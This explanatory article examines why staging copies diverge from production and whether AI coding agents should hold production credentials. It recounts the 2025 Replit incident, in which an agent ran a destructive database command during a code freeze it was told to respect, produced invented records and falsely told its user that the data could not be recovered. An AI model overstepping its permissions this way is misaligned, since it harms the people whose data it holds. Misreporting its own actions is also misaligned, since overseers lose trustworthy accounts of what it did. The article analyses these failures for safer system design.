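# Staging-production divergence and the pressure to give AI agents production access

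## Why software teams keep a copy of the live system, and what changes when an agent uses it

A company that runs software for the public usually runs several instances of it. One, called production, serves the customers and holds their data. The others are copies where engineers can test changes without affecting customers. Some teams give part of this work to an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and reading the results. These teams have to decide which instances the agent can access. The copies are safer, but they differ from production in ways that can spoil the agent's work. When that happens often enough, the team is tempted to give the agent access to production.

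### An online shop and its copies

An online shop, for example, has its own code for showing products and taking orders, but it depends on three other services: a database of customers' names, addresses and past orders; a payment provider that charges cards; and an email service that sends receipts. In production all three are real, so a wrong command can lose an order, charge a card twice or send a test message to forty thousand people.

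Before a change reaches that system, the shop's team tries it in staging, a copy of the system meant to resemble production. Each programmer also keeps a smaller copy on a laptop, the development environment. This arrangement has standard rules. The hosting company Heroku introduced one set, the Twelve-Factor App, in 2011 to help developers avoid common pitfalls in cloud deployment, according to *Evolving Twelve-Factor*. The first rule, *I. Codebase*, treats the production site, every staging site and every programmer's local copy as running instances of one codebase. Their versions may differ, since a programmer has changes that aren't yet in staging, and staging has changes that aren't yet in production.

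Configuration is what tells the instances apart. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config* defines it as everything likely to vary between them, which includes the addresses of the database and other services, the credentials for outside services, and the instance's own web address. The Twelve-Factor App's *IV. Backing services* adds that the code should make no distinction between a local service and one that another company runs, so that a team can swap one database for another by editing a single setting. In the shop, then, three settings determine whether an order is a rehearsal or a sale. The team might fill them in like this:

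| Service | Production | Staging | Programmer's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Live records | A second database with invented or masked records | A small local database |
| Payment provider | Live account, which charges cards | Test account, which moves no money | A mock |
| Email service | Sends receipts to customers | Sends everything to one inbox that the team reads | A mock |

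A mock stands in for a service and returns prepared answers instead of doing the real work. Masking means replacing personal or secret values in copied data with harmless ones. The shop may also keep a read replica, a copy of the production database that people can query but not change. The replica receives updates continuously or from periodic snapshots. Nobody can delete an order through it, but anyone who can query it can read real customers' addresses unless the team has masked them.

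A production credential is a password, key, token or connection string that lets its holder read or change production. (A connection string is a line of text with a database's address and, usually, a user name and password.) Staging and production run the same code, so the credentials in each system's settings largely determine which data that code can read or change. If someone pastes the production connection string into staging's settings, and the network allows the connection, the staging site will write its test orders into the live customer database.

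### What separation was for

Staging sites, development machines and sandboxes (where a program runs with restricted access to files and the network) are isolated environments, where an agent can act without affecting production. Separation is the rule that an agent working in one of these environments must have no way to act on production. Security engineers first wrote this rule for people, and most of the arguments for it are still theirs.

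One reason to keep a copy is to catch faults before release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards called *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. In it, NIST tells organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment for flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility and deliberate malice before putting them into operation. Activity in the test environment must not affect operations, and operational information must not enter the test environment, where more people can usually see it. The barrier between the two may be physical or logical. For the shop, a physical barrier would mean separate machines, and a logical one might be two databases on the same machine with different passwords. NIST lets each organisation decide how strong a logical barrier has to be.

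The catalogue also limits who can change production, more to guard against ignorance than ill will. A change to one component may have far-reaching effects on the business processes that depend on it, and NIST notes that these relationships are "in some cases, unknown to developers". A programmer at the shop who renames a column in the customer database may not know that the warehouse prints its packing lists from that column. For selected components, NIST goes as far as dual authorisation, under which two qualified people must approve and implement a change together.

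European Union law requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to separate production from the environments where they develop and test software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out how these firms must manage technology risk. Its tenth recital, as reproduced by Europalov, calls for "strict separation" and says this is to prevent unintended and unauthorised access to production data, and its modification or deletion. Given current development practices, the recital also allows a firm to test in production in exceptional circumstances if it can justify doing so. The lawmakers made that exception for ordinary software development and did not mention agents.

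### Dev/prod parity

A copy catches faults only so far as it behaves like the original. The tenth Twelve-Factor rule, The Twelve-Factor App's *X. Dev/prod parity*, puts this as an instruction: "Keep development, staging, and production as similar as possible". It traces the trouble to three gaps, which the web developer Scott Walkinshaw lists in his guide for WordPress sites, Walkinshaw, in *Twelve-Factor WordPress App #10*:

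- The time gap: a developer may work on code for days, weeks or even months before it goes into production.
- The personnel gap: developers write the code and operations engineers deploy it.
- The tools gap: the developer's machine may run one web server, database and operating system (Nginx, SQLite, OS X) while production runs others (Apache, MySQL, Linux).

The Twelve-Factor App offers a remedy for each gap. An earlier draft of its rule has developers deploy their code within hours or even minutes of writing it, and has them help with the deployment and watch how the code behaves in production. To close the tools gap, every instance should use the same type and version of each supporting service. Programmers often prefer a light database such as SQLite on the laptop and a heavier one such as PostgreSQL in production, and they rely on adapters, libraries that let the same code talk to either.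 The Twelve-Factor App rejects this practice because adapters don't remove every small incompatibility, and code that passed every test then fails in production. For instance, SQLite will by default store the word "two" in a column meant for whole numbers, while PostgreSQL returns an error.

The draft describes such failures as infrequent but "maddening to debug". The case for parity therefore rests on the friction that accumulates over an application's lifetime. The rule is based on the experience of people who host software for a living and includes no measurements of that friction. O'Reilly's *Environment parity for rapidly deployed cloud-native apps* makes the same point in terms of predictability, which falls as the gap between environments widens, and adds that teams usually learn the consequences too late.

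Parity in this sense covers the type and version of a service, but not the records inside it. The shop's team can install the same PostgreSQL everywhere in an afternoon, but it cannot install the payment provider. Parity in data also conflicts with separation, because the easiest way to make staging's customer records resemble the real ones is to copy them from production, and NIST's control is meant to prevent that flow of information.

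Agents also change how well the remedies work. An agent can write a change in minutes, which shrinks the time gap. But the remedy for the personnel gap was to have developers help deploy their own code and watch how it behaves in production, and an agent without production access can't do this. One party again writes the code and another deploys it, as was the case before the Twelve-Factor rules.

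### How an agent works, and what limits it

A language model on its own only produces text. What makes it an agent is the software around it, which engineers call the harness; Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, count among its parts the tools, sandboxes, permission boundaries and execution loops that connect the model's output to real actions. The loop is simple. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a programmer's own machine:

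1. The harness combines the user's request with other instructions into a text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command.
3. The harness executes the call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and can try again in the light of what happened.

The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. Suppose the shop's team asks an agent why a few customers each week pay and never get a receipt. Working in staging, the agent reads the code that sends receipts, places a test order and sees that the email went out. It tries again with a larger basket and then with a foreign address, and the email goes out each time. The agent then ends the loop by reporting that it cannot reproduce the fault, or by changing something that could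 plausibly be the cause and reporting a fix. All its evidence came from staging, so if staging lacks whatever causes the fault, more retries there will not find it.

Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, which is more than most people will read one by one. Harnesses therefore set limits on the agent's loop, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum step counts, cost ceilings and timeouts among them. These limits restrict how long an agent runs but do little to restrict what it can affect, since a single command can empty a table.

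An agent's credentials determine what it can read or change. An instruction such as "do not modify customer data" is text in the prompt, and it affects which commands the model is likely to request. The database receives only a command, a user name and a password, and it checks whether that user may run that command. It therefore runs a deletion from an account with delete permission, whatever the prompt contained, and rejects one from a read-only account, even if the model has misunderstood the task or someone has planted a misleading instruction in a file the agent reads. This reasoning underlies the preference Zhou and colleagues describe for permissions that the harness enforces while the agent runs, rather than constraints written into prompts.

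Codex has both layers, and they are easy to confuse. At the start of a conversation, the harness inserts a message describing the sandbox to the model: which folders it can write to, what network access it has, and when it should ask the user for permission. The sandbox itself is a separate mechanism and, according to Bolin, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user adds through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. So if the shop's team adds a database tool and configures it with the production connection string, the agent can reach production through that tool, however tightly the shell is restricted.

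An agent may also hold credentials that nobody meant to give it. The Twelve-Factor App advises keeping credentials out of the code and in environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to each program it starts. This prevents leaks through the codebase, but a program started from a terminal normally inherits the terminal's variables. If a programmer loads the production settings in a terminal and later starts an agent there, the agent may receive them unless the harness filters them out. To confirm that the agent is separated from production, a team therefore has to check which credentials and connections the agent can reach. Even full separation deliberately leaves one indirect route open, because code that the agent writes will run with production's credentials once people have reviewed and released it.

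### The dilemma

The receipts went missing because some of the shop's oldest accounts hold two email addresses in one field, which the email service rejects. Staging contains only invented customers with one address each, so the agent could not have found the fault there. A divergence is a difference like this one, between an isolated environment and production, that can change the result of a task. Engineers call it drift when the difference grows over time because production changes and the copy does not. Fidelity is how closely an isolated environment reproduces the production behaviour that a given task depends on, so it varies by task. The same staging site would have been adequate for correcting a spelling mistake on the returns page.

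With the production connection string, the agent could have listed the affected orders in one query and seen what they had in common. If the string belongs to the account that the shop's own code uses, the agent could also overwrite every customer record. Making staging more like production helps the agent, but each real record or live service the team adds brings back some of the exposure that staging was meant to avoid.

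Teams have responded in four ways. They can keep agents out of production altogether and have people do the tasks that no copy can support. They can give agents working production credentials, reasoning that the job is in production and that a copy will always lack something the job needs. They can build better copies, with data and behaviour close enough to production that agents seldom need the real system. Or they can grant limited access, such as letting agents read but not write, or make particular changes only with a person's approval.

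## How staging environments, replicas and mocks come to differ from production

Each of these four answers depends on where the copy differs from production and whether the agent's task involves that difference. Soto (2025), in *Why Your Staging Database Never Matches Production*, sorts the differences inside a database into three groups: old data, changed structure, and deliberate alterations to protect customers. Soto writes for Neon, which sells an alternative to staging databases, and gives examples rather than measurements. But the mechanisms are ordinary features of databases, and a team can check for most of them in its own system. Mocks, settings and the absence of customers create other differences outside the database.

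### Stale data

A snapshot holds the database as it stood at one moment. Teams usually export the production database to a file, load the file into staging and repeat this on a schedule. Soto points out that staging is up to 24 hours behind production with a nightly refresh and up to 168 hours behind with a weekly one. A database that took 30 minutes to load at 100 gigabytes takes hours at a terabyte, and staging may be unusable in the meantime. A streaming replica receives each change from production as it happens and usually runs seconds behind, or longer under heavy load. People sometimes call both of these "replicas", so an agent that is told only that it is querying "the replica" can't tell whether the data is seconds or weeks old.

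Suppose that a customer record changes on average once every 30 days, at random moments and at a steady rate. The probability that it has changed since a snapshot taken *t* days ago is then 1 − e^(−t/30), or about 21% for a 7-day-old snapshot. A task that reads ten independent records from this snapshot has about a 90% chance of reading at least one stale record, because the probability that all ten are current is e^(−70/30), or about 10%.

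| Age of the copy | A given record is stale | At least one of ten is stale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (streaming replica) | 0.0002% | 0.002% |
| 1 day | 3% | 28% |
| 7 days | 21% | 90% |
| 30 days | 63% | over 99.9% |

If a team refreshes staging weekly, the ten-record task's chance of meeting a stale record reaches 90% only just before each refresh and averages about 61% over the week. The steady rate is a simplification, since some customers change their details every week and others never do. Agents doing support work probably meet stale records more often than the formula predicts, because the customers who write in tend to be the ones whose records have just changed. Agents working on old, settled orders meet them less often.

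Stale data produces no error message. If a customer updated her address four days ago but a fault in the code that prints the labels sent her parcel to the old one, an agent investigating her complaint with last week's snapshot would find only the old address and conclude that she never updated it.

Identifiers cause another version of this mistake. A database numbers new customers in sequence, so after staging is refreshed from production, both systems continue from the same number. In Soto's example, both hold 10,000 users at the refresh. Overnight tests then create users 10,001 to 10,050 in staging, while real customers receive the same numbers in production. User 10,025 is now a test account in staging and a paying customer in production. An agent that takes a user number from a support ticket and looks it up in staging will find a complete and plausible record of the wrong person.

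To save time, some teams copy only the core tables to staging and leave out logs and analytics. The shop's agent might then find no record of a receipt in staging's email log and conclude that the code never tried to send one, when the log is empty because nobody copied it.

### Small and masked data

Staging tables are often small, which keeps them cheap and the tests fast. Suppose the shop's team asks an agent to add a database constraint that allows at most one address in each row's email field. If one row in a million breaks this rule, a staging table of 10,000 randomly chosen rows has about a 1% chance of containing an offending row. In the other 99% of cases, the agent adds the constraint, sees no error and reports that the change is safe. But a production table of 50 million rows contains about 50 offending rows, and PostgreSQL by default checks existing rows when someone adds a constraint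 of this kind, so the change fails on release.

The team would need to copy about three million random rows for a 95% chance of seeing the fault beforehand. Even that estimate is generous because it assumes random selection. The accounts with two addresses are among the shop's oldest, so a team that copied only its newest customers would never see one, however many it copied.

Slow queries can also go unnoticed in staging because its tables are small. A database chooses how to run a query based partly on table sizes and the available indexes, which let it find rows without reading the whole table. Soto describes a query that finishes in 50 milliseconds on a small staging table but times out after 30 seconds in production. An agent investigating a slow page may time that query in staging, wrongly rule it out and rewrite unrelated code.

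Masking changes the data deliberately. If a script replaced the contents of every email field with one random address, the shop's fault would disappear from staging, and the agent could not reproduce the missing receipts even if the team had copied all 50 million rows.

Masking can also create faults that production doesn't have. If a masking script scrambles customer numbers in one table but not in another, the database can no longer match orders to customers, and an agent may try to fix code that already works. Random street addresses break up the geographic clusters that delivery zones depend on. Some scripts generate new random values at each refresh, so a test can pass before a refresh and fail after it with no change to the code.

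Masking scripts also need upkeep. When a developer adds a column with sensitive contents and nobody updates the script, the next refresh copies that column unmasked. Some teams skip the script altogether. In *AI strategy blind spot*, Singh and Bidasaria describe developers who copy production data because that is the fastest way to get realistic data. The copies can then stay in test systems for years. Such old data is too outdated for the agent to rely on, but it still exposes real customers.

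### Mocked services

A mock returns whatever its author expected the real service to return. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) treats existing mocks as a source of developers' knowledge about how a component should be used, which can help a language model write more realistic tests. But a mock also preserves its author's errors and any facts that have changed since it was written.

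The shop's payment mock could embody several such assumptions:

- **Error codes.** The mock returns "declined" for every failed charge, while the provider uses separate codes for an expired card and for suspected fraud.
- **Rate limits.** The mock accepts any number of requests, while the provider starts refusing them above a certain rate.
- **Timing.** The mock answers at once. The provider occasionally takes so long that the shop's code gives up waiting, although the charge went through.
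- **Changed fields.** The provider renamed a field last month, and the mock still uses the old name.

The most damaging assumption in a mock is that the real service responds instantly. Code that retries a charge after a timeout passes every test against such a mock, but in production it can charge a customer twice. Signadot, which sells test environments, notes that timeouts, retries and serialization errors (failures in converting data for transmission) never occur in a mocked test. People also tend to mock the services that are hardest to observe. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, cite an earlier finding that 83% of tests with mocks use them because the real dependency is hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable.

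Many outside services offer a test account, or sandbox, which runs the provider's own software and is usually closer to production than a mock, though its limits can differ. *The Sandbox Your Agent Didn't Notice Was Real*, a blog post about agents' tools, mentions an email sandbox capped at five messages an hour and a telephone service whose sandbox only accepts verified numbers. An agent emailing receipts through the first sandbox would see the sixth in an hour fail, and might add code to handle a limit that production doesn't have.

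In the post's main story, a developer got around that cap by putting the production key into staging for an afternoon and then forgot about it. An agent later rehearsed an overdue-payment procedure in staging and emailed a real former customer. The post doesn't name the team, so the story is hard to verify, but the mechanism is credible. The email tool had the same name and description with either key, and a dozen of the agent's other tools were mocks, so the agent had no evidence that this message would reach anyone.

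### Mocks that agents write

When an agent writes both the code and the mock, it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the agent believes that the payment provider reports a declined card as an ordinary reply with the status "declined", but the provider actually raises an error. The agent writes code that reads the status and a mock that returns it, so the test passes. The first declined card in production then crashes the checkout. A programmer working alone can make the same mistake, but an agent is more exposed to it because test results are fed back to the model as it works, and it often stops when the tests pass.

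Whether agents use mocks more than people do depends on how you count. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. They used the author and co-author names on each commit to identify agents' work. Of the commits that touched tests, 11,035 were by agents and 158,326 were not. Mocks were added in 36% of the agthe agents' commits and 26% of the other commits.

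Some of that gap could exist because agents and people work on different projects, so Hora and Robbes also compared them within the same repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others, a small effect by their statistical measure. In 282 repositories with fewer agent commits, the difference was negligible. They detected mocks by searching the code for names containing words like "mock", "stub" or "fake", which shows that a commit added a mock but not whether the test needed one.

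Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, found no such gap in Java. They compared 18,375 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that didn't, from 391 repositories. Within a repository, the odds that a newly added test created a mock were 0.85 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.19), so agents may create mocks somewhat less often than people or somewhat more. The count leaves out mocks shared by a whole class of tests, which are common in Java. Together, the two studies support at most a modest tendency for agents to mock more, in some languages and projects.

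The accuracy of mocks matters more than their frequency, and the evidence on accuracy is less reassuring. Ning and colleagues illustrate what a good mock can catch with a payment function that should retry after a timeout and stop once the bank authorises the charge. A faulty version requests authorisation again after the bank has already given it. Both versions report success, so a test that checks only the result passes both. A mock that counts the calls and requires exactly two catches the extra request.

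Ning and colleagues tested whether agents write mocks of this quality. They took tests for 165 pieces of Java and Python code, removed the mocks, and had six language models and three coding agents write replacements. They withheld the real dependencies' code and cut off the network, so an agent had to infer how each dependency behaved. The shop's agent is in a similar position with a payment provider whose software it can't read.

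Almost every test that the agents finished ran and passed, but their mocks matched the originals much less well. On the Python tasks, the agents averaged 49% for reproducing the prepared answers, on a score that penalises both missing and wrong entries. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the model inside all three agents, scored 64% on the prepared return values when it worked without an agent's tools. The agents did better on Java, at 69%. Raising the time limit from one minute to ten got more tests to run, up to a point, but did not make the mocks more faithful.

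These scores measure agreement with developers' own mocks, and a different prepared answer may also be valid, so 49% doesn't mean that half the answers were wrong about the real service. The time-limit result is more informative. An agent working in a loop can correct a mock that makes a test crash, because the crash appears in the output, but it sees no sign of a problem when a mock returns the wrong value and the test still passes.

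Old mocks have the same weakness. Hora and Robbes warn that mocks stop matching the real code as it changes, and someone then has to revise tests that still pass. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than human ones of the same size, but modified existing tests less often, in 5 to 8 fewer of every 100 pull requests. They also cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which three coding agents repaired failing tests and did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. If tests with mocks follow this pattern, a project that relies on agents will accumulate mocks faster than it updates them.

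Some teams try to limit mocking with standing instructions to their agents. The browser-use project tells agents "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits in the project that added mocks, and two of those apparently fell outside the exception. Such instructions are fairly rare. Of roughly 112,000 instruction files for the agent Claude Code on GitHub in October 2025, about 13,000 mentioned mocks.

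### Drift in schema, configuration and permissions

A database's schema defines its tables, their columns and the rules that connect them. Teams change it through migrations, scripts that they run in the same order on every copy of the database, so in principle all the copies end up with the same schema. Soto lists ways this fails. An engineer alters a production table by hand in an emergency and forgets to write the migration. Another migration fails in staging because of an odd test record, and the team marks it as skipped, so the version number advances although the schema hasn't changed. Someone adds an index to production to speed up a query but not to staging.

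An agent that reads the schema in staging treats it as the production schema. It may write code for a column that production lacks, or a migration that adds a column production already has, and either will fail on release. Staging can have current data and still have an outdated schema, because logical replication, a PostgreSQL method for sending changes from one database to another, copies changes to rows but not to the schema.

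Configuration drifts in much the same way, but a settings change often leaves no script behind. After an outage, the shop's engineers might raise the payment timeout from 5 seconds to 30 in production but not in staging. An agent that sees payments time out in staging will then try to fix a problem that production no longer has. The hosting company Upsun's *Checklist* (2026) describes such differences as compounding with every release and manual change, until agents act on context that no longer reflects reality. The supporting software sometimes differs too. Real Python's *staging environment* gives the example of Redis, a fast store for temporary data, which may run on one machine in staging and on a cluster in production. Some commands that touch several items at once work on the single machine but fail on the cluster.

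Permissions in staging and production often differ on purpose. Staging holds nothing valuable, so teams tend to give every account there full rights, while production accounts get only the rights their jobs require, in line with NIST's advice to limit who can change production. An agent can therefore build and test a feature that creates a temporary table, and then have it fail in production because the shop's account there isn't allowed to create tables. A command's success in staging doesn't show that the production account is allowed to run it.

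### Missing traffic

Even a staging system with the same code, data and settings as production would lack customers. *7 reasons why your staging environment sucks*, from Loadmill, a company that sells testing tools, reports that most staging environments its author had tested were fast even when the real application was slow, because nobody else was using them.

Some faults only appear when several people use a system at once. Suppose the shop's code checks that an item is in stock and, 20 milliseconds later, reduces the count by one. If two customers buy the last item within those 20 milliseconds, both orders go through. During a sale with five orders a second for one item, the chance that another order arrives in the gap is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. An agent that places test orders one after another will never trigger this fault, so it could mistake a thousand successful orders for strong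 evidence that the code is correct.

Teams can generate artificial traffic, but Real Python warns against using a trial at 1% of production traffic to predict behaviour under full load. At 1% of the sale's order rate, the chance of a collision falls from 10% to 0.1%. Artificial customers, like mocks, also do only what their author thought of.

### Why copies decay

Most of these differences have known fixes. A team can refresh the data more often, correct the masking script, or apply the forgotten migration. But teams usually give this work low priority, because customers don't complain and the shop doesn't lose sales when staging falls behind, as they do when production breaks. Nobody outside the company notices the problem, and the people inside learn to work around it.

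A neglected staging environment eventually causes a fault in production, but the team may never trace the fault back to staging. Increment's *Center stage* therefore advises engineers who want a staging environment to record outages and their causes, and to bring the numbers to meetings where colleagues oppose the expense. It also finds that ownership of staging is unsettled. Companies tend to give it to the testing department, although the infrastructure team builds production and would be better placed to copy it. The problem grows when many teams each run their own service, because each team has much more reason to maintain its production service than the copy that other teams test against.

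Mocks also become less accurate over time, and neglecting them leads to further neglect. Signadot observes that when automated tests stop predicting how staging behaves, people check by hand in staging instead and pay less attention to the tests. The team then has less reason to repair the tests or the mocks inside them.

Experienced engineers partly make up for a neglected staging system with unwritten knowledge. They know, for example, that its search results are always wrong and that its payment errors mean nothing. Unless someone puts that knowledge in the prompt or in a file the agent reads, an agent will assume that production has the same quirks. Decay that a team has tolerated for years can therefore become a serious obstacle once agents work in staging.

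Teams can limit drift by keeping each copy only briefly. MongoDB's *Safe Software Deployments* recommends destroying and recreating environments at regular intervals, which resets many of the accumulated deviations, and Soto argues for database branches for the same reason. A new copy has a current schema and, if the team fills it from production, current data. It still has masked records, a stand-in for the payment provider and no customers, because the team chose those differences to keep tests from harming anyone.

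## The case for keeping agents out of production

People who would keep agents out of production accept that some tasks will always fail in staging and leave those to a person. At the shop, the agent could write a query to find the customers whose receipts went missing, but a programmer would run it.

### What a missing credential prevents

A team that gives an agent write access to production needs some other way to stop harmful commands. It can put instructions in the prompt or place a filter between the agent and the database. Whichever it chooses has to work every time, including on commands that nobody foresaw. Suppose the shop's filter blocks `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table. The agent could do as much damage by overwriting every row, loading an old backup over the live data, or running a script whose name doesn't show what it does.

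Small failure rates also add up. If one in every 100,000 commands is harmful and gets past both the instructions and the filter, an agent that runs 200 commands a day for 250 working days a year has about a 39% chance of causing harm in that year (1 − e^(−0.5)).

A team could have a second language model check each command. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check in *Agentic Data Environments*. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 a database query, the first 100 rows of its result and a simple rule, such as that an average quantity must stay below 30, and asked whether the query broke the rule. Over 13 queries, the models reached an F1 score of only 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missed violations and false alarms lower the score. The test was small, newer models may do better, and judging an average from 100 rows is a different skill from recognising a destructive command.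 Still, the result is evidence against assuming that one model can reliably check another's queries.

Without a credential, the agent can't log in to the production database, so the team doesn't need a list of harmful commands to block. The drawback is that harmless commands fail too. The protection also fails if the agent can find a credential, and teams sometimes leave one within reach by mistake, as when a developer forgot a production email key in staging.

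### Gradual benefits and abrupt costs

Ang and colleagues begin by defining the value of automation as its benefits minus its costs. The benefits accumulate over many small successes, while the costs come all at once and are hard to reverse, as when an agent deletes a production database, causes a cloud outage or leaks data. An agent that saves the shop's team 20 minutes a day saves about 80 hours over a year of 240 working days. One command that empties the orders table could do more than 80 hours' worth of damage in an afternoon.

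They conclude that "best-effort" safety is not enough, and that higher average reliability won't persuade people to use agents for important work while a catastrophe remains plausible. Reliability measures how often an agent fails, but the size of the worst failure depends on what the agent can reach. A better model might halve the number of tasks the shop's agent gets wrong, but the largest possible loss stays the same if the agent's account can still delete every order. Taking away the credential reduces that loss.

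They argue partly from psychology, citing research on automation and attitudes to risk to show that one memorable failure can discourage people out of proportion to its likelihood. This helps explain why companies hesitate but doesn't justify it, since people who overestimate a danger may give up too much to avoid it. A better reason for caution is that agents often work on the records a business relies on, where an error can spread to other systems before anyone notices it.

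Ang and colleagues want agents to explore isolated branches of live systems, under rules the database enforces on how data may move, instead of being kept out. Supporters of exclusion can accept their premise and reply that any team can remove an agent's credential today, whereas none of the branching databases that Ang and colleagues tested completed their benchmark.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

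Replit runs a website where people build and publish apps by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit around a database of business contacts. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the database.

The agent was able to do this because Replit at the time gave each app a single database for both testing and the live version, so the agent had direct access to live records during development work. In its account of the incident, SaaStr called this the biggest problem and said its team had never imagined that testing and the live version shared a database.

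Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, but it consisted only of written instructions. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's instruction file, `replit.md`, prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. SaaStr writes that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters during freezes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that Lemkin mentioned the eleven warnings in a video about other errors, including a database of 4,000 invented people, so they may not have concerned the freeze.

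Much of the familiar story comes from messages that the agent produced when Lemkin questioned it afterwards:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent, while working in development, deleted production data | Lemkin's posts, confirmed by Replit's chief executive |
| It ran `npm run db:push` without permission | The agent's messages, in Lemkin's screenshots |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | The agent's messages; SaaStr later repeated the figures |
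| The agent "panicked" when queries returned nothing | The agent's messages |
| Nobody could recover the data | The agent's messages; this was false |

Some of the agent's messages are more trustworthy than others. The model probably had a record of the command it named, because earlier commands stay in the prompt, but it had no such record of panic. When asked to explain a mistake, a model writes a plausible explanation, and people often say they "panicked" when explaining their own mistakes. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been building the app for only days.

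Even the order of events is uncertain. The agent first reported that the database appeared empty. PC Gamer quotes it as saying that something must have happened earlier to clear the data. Lemkin then asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission, and it answered yes. If the tables were already empty when the agent looked, an earlier command may have emptied them. The Stack notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

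If the agent did name the right command, the case illustrates the weakness of filters, because one that looked for `DROP TABLE` in the agent's commands would have found nothing to block. `npm run` starts whichever script a project has defined under the given name, and a script called `db:push` usually changes the database to match the schema in the code. The database company Prisma warns that such commands are for development only and will delete any data that no longer fits the schema.

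The data was recovered, although the agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Fortune also describes him recovering the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described the rollback feature, including its effect on databases.

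Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He wrote that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically and was working on staging environments and a planning-only mode for the agent. NDTV reported that he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent had lacked the right internal documentation. On 1 August Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation and that a new database screen made it easier to tell development from production.

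The code freeze proved harder to fix. The Register reports that Lemkin wrote on 20 July that nobody could enforce a freeze in such apps, and that the agent broke another one seconds later. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce freezes either. Separate databases work even if the agent ignores a freeze. With them, the same command would have emptied a test database, and Lemkin might have lost an hour.

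The incident is strong evidence against relying on instructions, but weaker evidence against giving agents carefully limited production access, because nobody at SaaStr had weighed the risk and decided to hand over a credential. It is also a poor example of an irreversible loss, although Ang and colleagues cite it as an example of catastrophic failure. The Stack considers "production" a grand word for a hastily built pet project, and Lemkin had the data back by the day after he reported it missing, because a backup existed and he tried the rollback even though the agent had told him not to bother.

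### Replit's two databases

Replit now gives every app a development database, where the user and the agent experiment, and a production database for the published version. The `DATABASE_URL` setting points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The agent cannot modify the production database, but a user can turn on editing and change live records by hand.

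The design is less strict than full exclusion, because for most apps the agent can query production data through a read replica. This exposes real customers' details to the agent, but also lets it investigate faults that appear only in real records, like the shop's double email addresses.

Replit's restriction covers the production database that Replit manages. Some apps use an outside database, whose connection string the user stores in the project's Secrets, and the agent can check Secrets, according to Replit's documentation. If that string grants write access, the agent may hold a working production credential. Copying an older app also copied its `DATABASE_URL`, so two apps and their published versions could all share one database. Replit did not shut down the last of these shared databases until June 2026.

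Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit then compares the two databases and works out which tables, columns and rules to change. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production, and applies the changes once the user approves them. Some things don't carry over, including permission grants and triggers (actions the database runs automatically when data changes), so a feature that relies on a trigger can work in development but fail in production.

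### What publishing still lets through

An agent without production access can still cause failures there, because people release the code it writes. Fortune (2026) describes mistakes in AI-generated code as common and capable of bringing down critical systems. If the shop's agent writes a faulty payment retry and someone releases it, the shop could charge customers twice.

Publishing can delete data too. If the agent renames the column `email` to `contact_email` in development, a tool that compares the two databases finds one column missing and another added. It would find the same difference if someone had deleted `email` and added an unrelated column. Replit prompts the user to confirm that the change is a rename. If the user doesn't, publishing drops the old column and every address in it.

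The usual reply is that a team can review what it releases and reverse it if necessary. Reviewing a release is more practical than supervising every command an agent runs. The agent may run hundreds of commands while it tries things out, but the team only has to approve the resulting changes, and can do so before they affect a customer. Human programmers' code goes through the same review, so keeping the agent out of production puts its mistakes where a careful team already looks for faults.

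How much the review catches depends on the reviewer. Vibe coding attracts people who can't read the code, and someone who doesn't know what a dropped column is may approve the change despite a warning. Automatic checks catch only the kinds of faults they are designed to find. Replit's publishing process includes a security scan, for example, but a security scan isn't designed to find a bug that charges a customer twice. A fault that occurs only when two customers use the app at once may not appear when one person tries the preview.

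Reversal works best when someone notices the fault quickly. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a user can return the production database to an earlier moment, up to 7 days back on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. Restoring the database doesn't restore the code, so the user must also roll the app back to the matching checkpoint and publish it again. If the shop lost its email column at 10:00 and the team noticed at 10:05, a restore would erase five minutes of orders.

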